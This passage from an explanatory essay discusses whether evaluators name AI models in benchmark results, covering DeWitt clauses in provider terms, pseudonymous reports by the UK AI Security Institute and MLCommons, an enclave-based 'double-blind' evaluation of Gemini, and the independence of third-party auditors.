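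DeWitt supports this by pointing to two later benchmarks, which he and his colleagues produced after the complaints to test databases with many simultaneous users. To avoid another fight, they reported results for only one system in each case. Vendors ignored both benchmarks, and DeWitt came to see this caution as a mistake. But he also suggests that vendors ignored them because neither reduced a system's results to a single number. The products might also have improved without public embarrassment, since relational databases were new in 1983.

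Competition over named results also had a drawback. Most vendors ran only one part of a later benchmark, Datamation, because that part gave them a simple figure for transactions per second. That figure was little help in predicting how a database would handle other work. Publishing names gives a company a reason to improve its product, but also a reason to concentrate on whichever number people quote.

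After DeWitt clauses spread, some researchers published comparisons that used pseudonyms for products. *A Comparison of Approaches to Large-Scale Data Analysis* (2009), by Pavlo, DeWitt and colleagues, compared the free software Hadoop with two commercial databases, Vertica and one identified only as "DBMS-X". Readers could learn how a conventional commercial database compared with Hadoop, but customers couldn't tell whether the results applied to the product they had bought. Luu describes a similar problem with blog posts that complain about "some commercial database". Readers may suspect Oracle, Microsoft or another vendor, so the complaint can hurt companies it wasn't about.

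### What AI providers' terms restrict

An AI provider's terms may restrict building a rival model, running a benchmark or publishing the results. These are separate restrictions, and the first is much easier to find in the largest providers' terms.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit customers from using its services to build a competing product, train a competing model or reverse engineer the services. These restrictions don't mention benchmarks. Customers also own the outputs they receive, which should make it easier to publish examples. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* bars customers from using output to develop competing models, with some exceptions. An evaluator who compares Claude with GPT and publishes the scores isn't building a model, but a company that later trained its own chatbot on the same answers could break both agreements.

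The method of collecting answers can also cause problems. Under OpenAI's *Education Terms*, users may not extract output automatically. Using a script to collect 500 answers from the ChatGPT website could break that rule even if OpenAI doesn't object to the published comparison. The API is more suitable for automated tests, although it doesn't reproduce the app.

Some AI companies restrict benchmarks directly. An undated customer agreement from xAI, the maker of Grok, forbids customers from using tools to "benchmark any Services". The same clause forbids scanning the service or trying to penetrate it, so xAI may have been thinking mainly of security. Read literally, the clause also covers an ordinary comparison of answers, even if nobody publishes the results. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports a more conventional DeWitt clause at Luma AI in *Prohibition on Publishing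 Benchmarks* (2026). Luma's terms, dated May 2026, forbid users from publishing benchmarks or performance information.

The company that hosts a model may have its own rules on benchmarking. ConductAtlas interprets the terms of Fireworks AI, which hosts models made by others, as prohibiting competitive benchmarking. An evaluator might therefore be free to test an open model on its own computers but not on Fireworks. A user on Google's developer forum concludes in the post *DeWitt Clause* that customers need Google's written consent to publish benchmark results for Cloud Spanner, a database. Anyone testing Gemini through Google Cloud should check whether the current version of that rule applies.

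In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. None of their 15 general categories covers the publication of benchmarks. This doesn't rule out such clauses, because they took the categories from Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms, and a rule found only at xAI could fall under a broad heading such as "platform abuse". They also found that providers' rules were often vague and, especially at Google, scattered across several documents. They proposed a standard addendum that would explicitly permit genuine research with ethical oversight.

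Named comparisons of the leading models are common. Arena, Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI all publish them, and OpenAI named Grok among the models it tested in its GDPval study. DeWitt clauses therefore probably explain few of the AI reports that leave names out. The clauses are still worth checking before a test starts, and an evaluator should save a dated copy of the terms because companies can change them. Anthropic, for example, can normally do so with 30 days' notice, but its changes don't apply retroactively.

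### Two organisations that have used both forms

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published results both with and without model names. In May 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it reported results for five models under colour names. Its December 2025 report on trends pooled the results of unnamed models. It named the models in individual evaluations in 2025 and 2026.

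The difference between the later reports makes sense. A report on how quickly AI is advancing can answer its main question without identifying each model, while an evaluation of one new model is of little use without its name. The colour names are harder to justify to readers, who could see differences between the five models but could not act on them. A plausible reason is that the institute needed companies' cooperation, because it could not compel them to provide unreleased models. This argument is much weaker for products anyone can buy.

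MLCommons decides whether to name systems according to how finished the benchmark is. For its official AILuminate safety benchmark, it publishes named results, with an overall grade and separate hazard grades for each system. Its draft jailbreak benchmark tests how well models resist attempts to make them ignore their safety rules. It covers open-weight models, whose trained networks anyone can download, and the published results leave out their names. MLCommons describes this omission as its policy for benchmarks in development but doesn't explain the policy there.

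The main reason in this case is probably that the scores may change as MLCommons improves the test. It can't be access, because nobody needs a company's permission to download an open-weight model. Even a small change in a system's score could change its official grade. A system gets "Good" if it gives 0.5 to 1.5 times as many violating responses as a reference system, and "Fair" if it gives more than 1.5 and up to 3 times as many.

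Suppose the reference system breaks the rules on 2% of prompts. The boundary between "Good" and "Fair" is then 3%. If a draft version of the grading software finds violations in 2.9% of a system's answers and the improved version finds 3.1%, the grade falls from "Good" to "Fair". On a test of 12,000 prompts, that difference is 24 answers. A company could spend months advertising the first grade, or trying to explain away the second, when only the grading software had changed.

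MLCommons also has to work with the companies whose products it grades. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Amazon and Anthropic among the organisations in the working group behind AILuminate. Their experience is useful, but companies that help to develop a test have an interest in how it presents their results. A rule that ties naming to the stage of the benchmark, set before MLCommons sees any scores, gives these companies less opportunity to lobby over a bad result.

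### How much a pseudonym protects

Pseudonyms are most useful when the evaluator needs something only the company can provide, such as an unreleased model or internal records. But companies that volunteer may be better behaved than those that refuse, and readers who don't know who took part can't judge how representative the group is.

The legal protection from using a pseudonym is less certain. Oracle's clause, as Luu quotes it, forbids customers to disclose benchmark results without permission, and it makes no exception for results that leave the product unnamed. Calling the product "DBMS-X" may make the company less likely to complain, or make a breach harder to prove, but the researchers have still disclosed the results. A pseudonym would help even less under xAI's wording, because the customer agrees not to run the benchmark at all. Written permission is safer in both cases.

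Readers may work out the names of anonymized models. If a report gives Model C's price, release month and maximum input length, a knowledgeable reader can compare these with public price lists. With only five candidates, one unusual detail may be enough. Scores on a public benchmark are even more revealing, because the reader can look for a model with the same scores. Before publication, the evaluator can ask someone outside the project to identify the models from the draft. If that person succeeds, the report needs either fewer details or the models' real names.

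Removing the details that would identify a product makes the test harder to repeat, because they often include the exact version and settings, which a good named benchmark records. An evaluator can deposit the full record with a journal editor or an auditor, who can confirm that it exists. Other researchers still can't rerun the test, so they have to trust the editor or auditor.

### What buyers and providers lose

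Suppose a report gives five customer-service models' rates of serious error as 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 12%. If the report names the models, a buyer whose work resembles the test can choose the one with the 1% rate. Without names, the buyer knows that one model is much worse than the others but not which one to avoid. Choosing at random would give an average error rate of 4% and a one-in-five chance of getting the worst model.

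When a report omits company names, the maker of the worst model may not recognise its own results. It can't correct a fault, or point out that the evaluator used the wrong setting, unless someone tells it which results are its own. The evaluator can do this privately and keep the public report anonymous. Customers then have to hope that the company fixes the problem, because they don't know which company to press.

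A study of how people react to an AI's mistakes may not need to name the product. Readers still need to know roughly what kind of system produced the answers, since results from a small, old model may not apply to a current one. A report that recommends a purchase has to include the name, because readers otherwise can't tell which product to buy.

### Conditions and delays

Some database companies allow named results under certain conditions. Luu quotes an IBM licence that lets customers publish benchmarks if they disclose the complete method, install the latest updates and follow all of IBM's tuning advice. Disclosing the method helps everyone. Requiring testers to follow all the tuning advice could be a problem, because a complex product may come with hundreds of pages of it, and the company could dismiss a poor result by finding one recommendation the tester missed.

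The database company PlanetScale has replaced its DeWitt clause with a more permissive rule. Dicken's *Transparency in benchmarking* explains that customers may publish results for anything except test versions of features, provided they give enough information for others to repeat the work. They must also let PlanetScale benchmark their products and publish the results, whatever their own terms say. That condition seems fair between competitors, but it could be awkward for a customer that sells software and only wants to report on the database it uses. AI providers could require repeatable results without adding this condition.

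An evaluator can also set its own conditions, such as a short delay before naming the companies. It might send each company its results, the test settings and some example answers, then allow 30 days for factual corrections. A company could show, for example, that a tool was switched off by mistake, but it couldn't withdraw because it disliked its score. The evaluator has to set the publication date before anyone sees the results and promise to publish unresolved objections alongside them.

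A long delay in naming the models makes the results much less useful. Artificial Analysis was testing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Naming the first model after six months would have helped few buyers. A longer delay is easier to defend if the report describes a security weakness that the company needs time to fix, though customers may need a private warning in the meantime.

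### The AVERI evaluation of Gemini

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) was one of the outside organisations in Google DeepMind's "double-blind" pilot of August 2026. AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with safety prompts from MLCommons. MINT Research reports that AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with written findings and some figures. The pilot made the model's name public but not its score, whereas a de-identified report publishes scores without names.

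The sealed environment described in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) is an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in its memory. Even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read the data. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, which both parties can check before they upload anything.

Google supplies the model and the code to run it, and the evaluator supplies the prompts and, if necessary, its own analysis code. Both may black out trade secrets in their code. To stop the hidden code from leaking data, it can use only functions from an approved list, none of which can connect to the network. After both sides approve the code, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to the agreed recipients.

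The pilot did not fully meet this design. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only open-source functions would have taken too much work, so AVERI agreed to proceed even though nobody outside Google could inspect or restrict all of the code. Google's own services also signed and verified the software's fingerprint. The arrangement still protected AVERI well against Google accidentally recording the prompts and training on them, but less well against Google deliberately reading them. Nothing in the account suggests that Google tried to do so.

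The term "double-blind" is open to another objection, because it refers only to the hidden prompts and weights. AVERI knew it was testing a Google model, and its own staff graded the answers, so their opinion of Google could have influenced the grades. "Mutually confidential" would be clearer. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, so the report is not an outside assessment of the method, though that doesn't make it wrong.

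The pilot was still an advance on earlier work. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK institute used only public material, including the old model GPT-2. The pilot protected a commercial model and prompts never before exposed to a model. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, citing earlier measurements of the chips. The legal agreements and code reviews took far more effort, so few ordinary buyers would find the method worthwhile.

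A score from a test run in an enclave can be published or kept private, because the parties decide before the test who receives the results. Google might be less willing to take part if the score were published, but the public would learn something about the product as well as the method.

### Audits with a public summary

Third-party auditors can publish some findings while keeping the evidence private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a framework that AVERI helped to develop, describes two safeguards. A "clean room" is an isolated place where auditors can examine sensitive information. A "clean team" consists of people who may see confidential material but take no part in their own organisation's competitive decisions. With both, an auditor could check a company's internal tests and publish a conclusion that names the company without releasing the prompts or the model.

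MINT Research reports that, from January 2028, a new Illinois law will require developers of the most advanced models with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits and publish summaries. These audits will check whether companies comply with safety rules, so they won't necessarily help a buyer decide which model writes better code or makes fewer mistakes with invoices.

Readers of a summary can't repeat the audit, so they have to rely on the auditor's independence. AVERI took no payment for testing Gemini. Its policy is to refuse cash from the leading AI companies and their executives, but it accepts free API use from several of those companies, including Google DeepMind. Its head, Miles Brundage, has suggested that the industry could pay into a common fund, or that companies could pay for an audit without choosing the auditor. Either arrangement would make it harder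 for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor.

Payment is only one source of pressure on auditors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1, a set of independence rules from the AI Evaluator Forum, for not covering recent employment and pending job offers, and argues that the rules can't stop a company from using future access as leverage. An unpaid auditor who hopes to test a company's next model still has a reason to go easy on the current one. These criticisms don't show that any particular auditor has changed a result.

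A published summary should disclose who chose and paid the auditor, what other ties the auditor has to the company, and whether the company could block or edit the findings. It should also identify the exact product and list the tests the auditor was not allowed to run. A company can disclose all of this without revealing confidential prompts.
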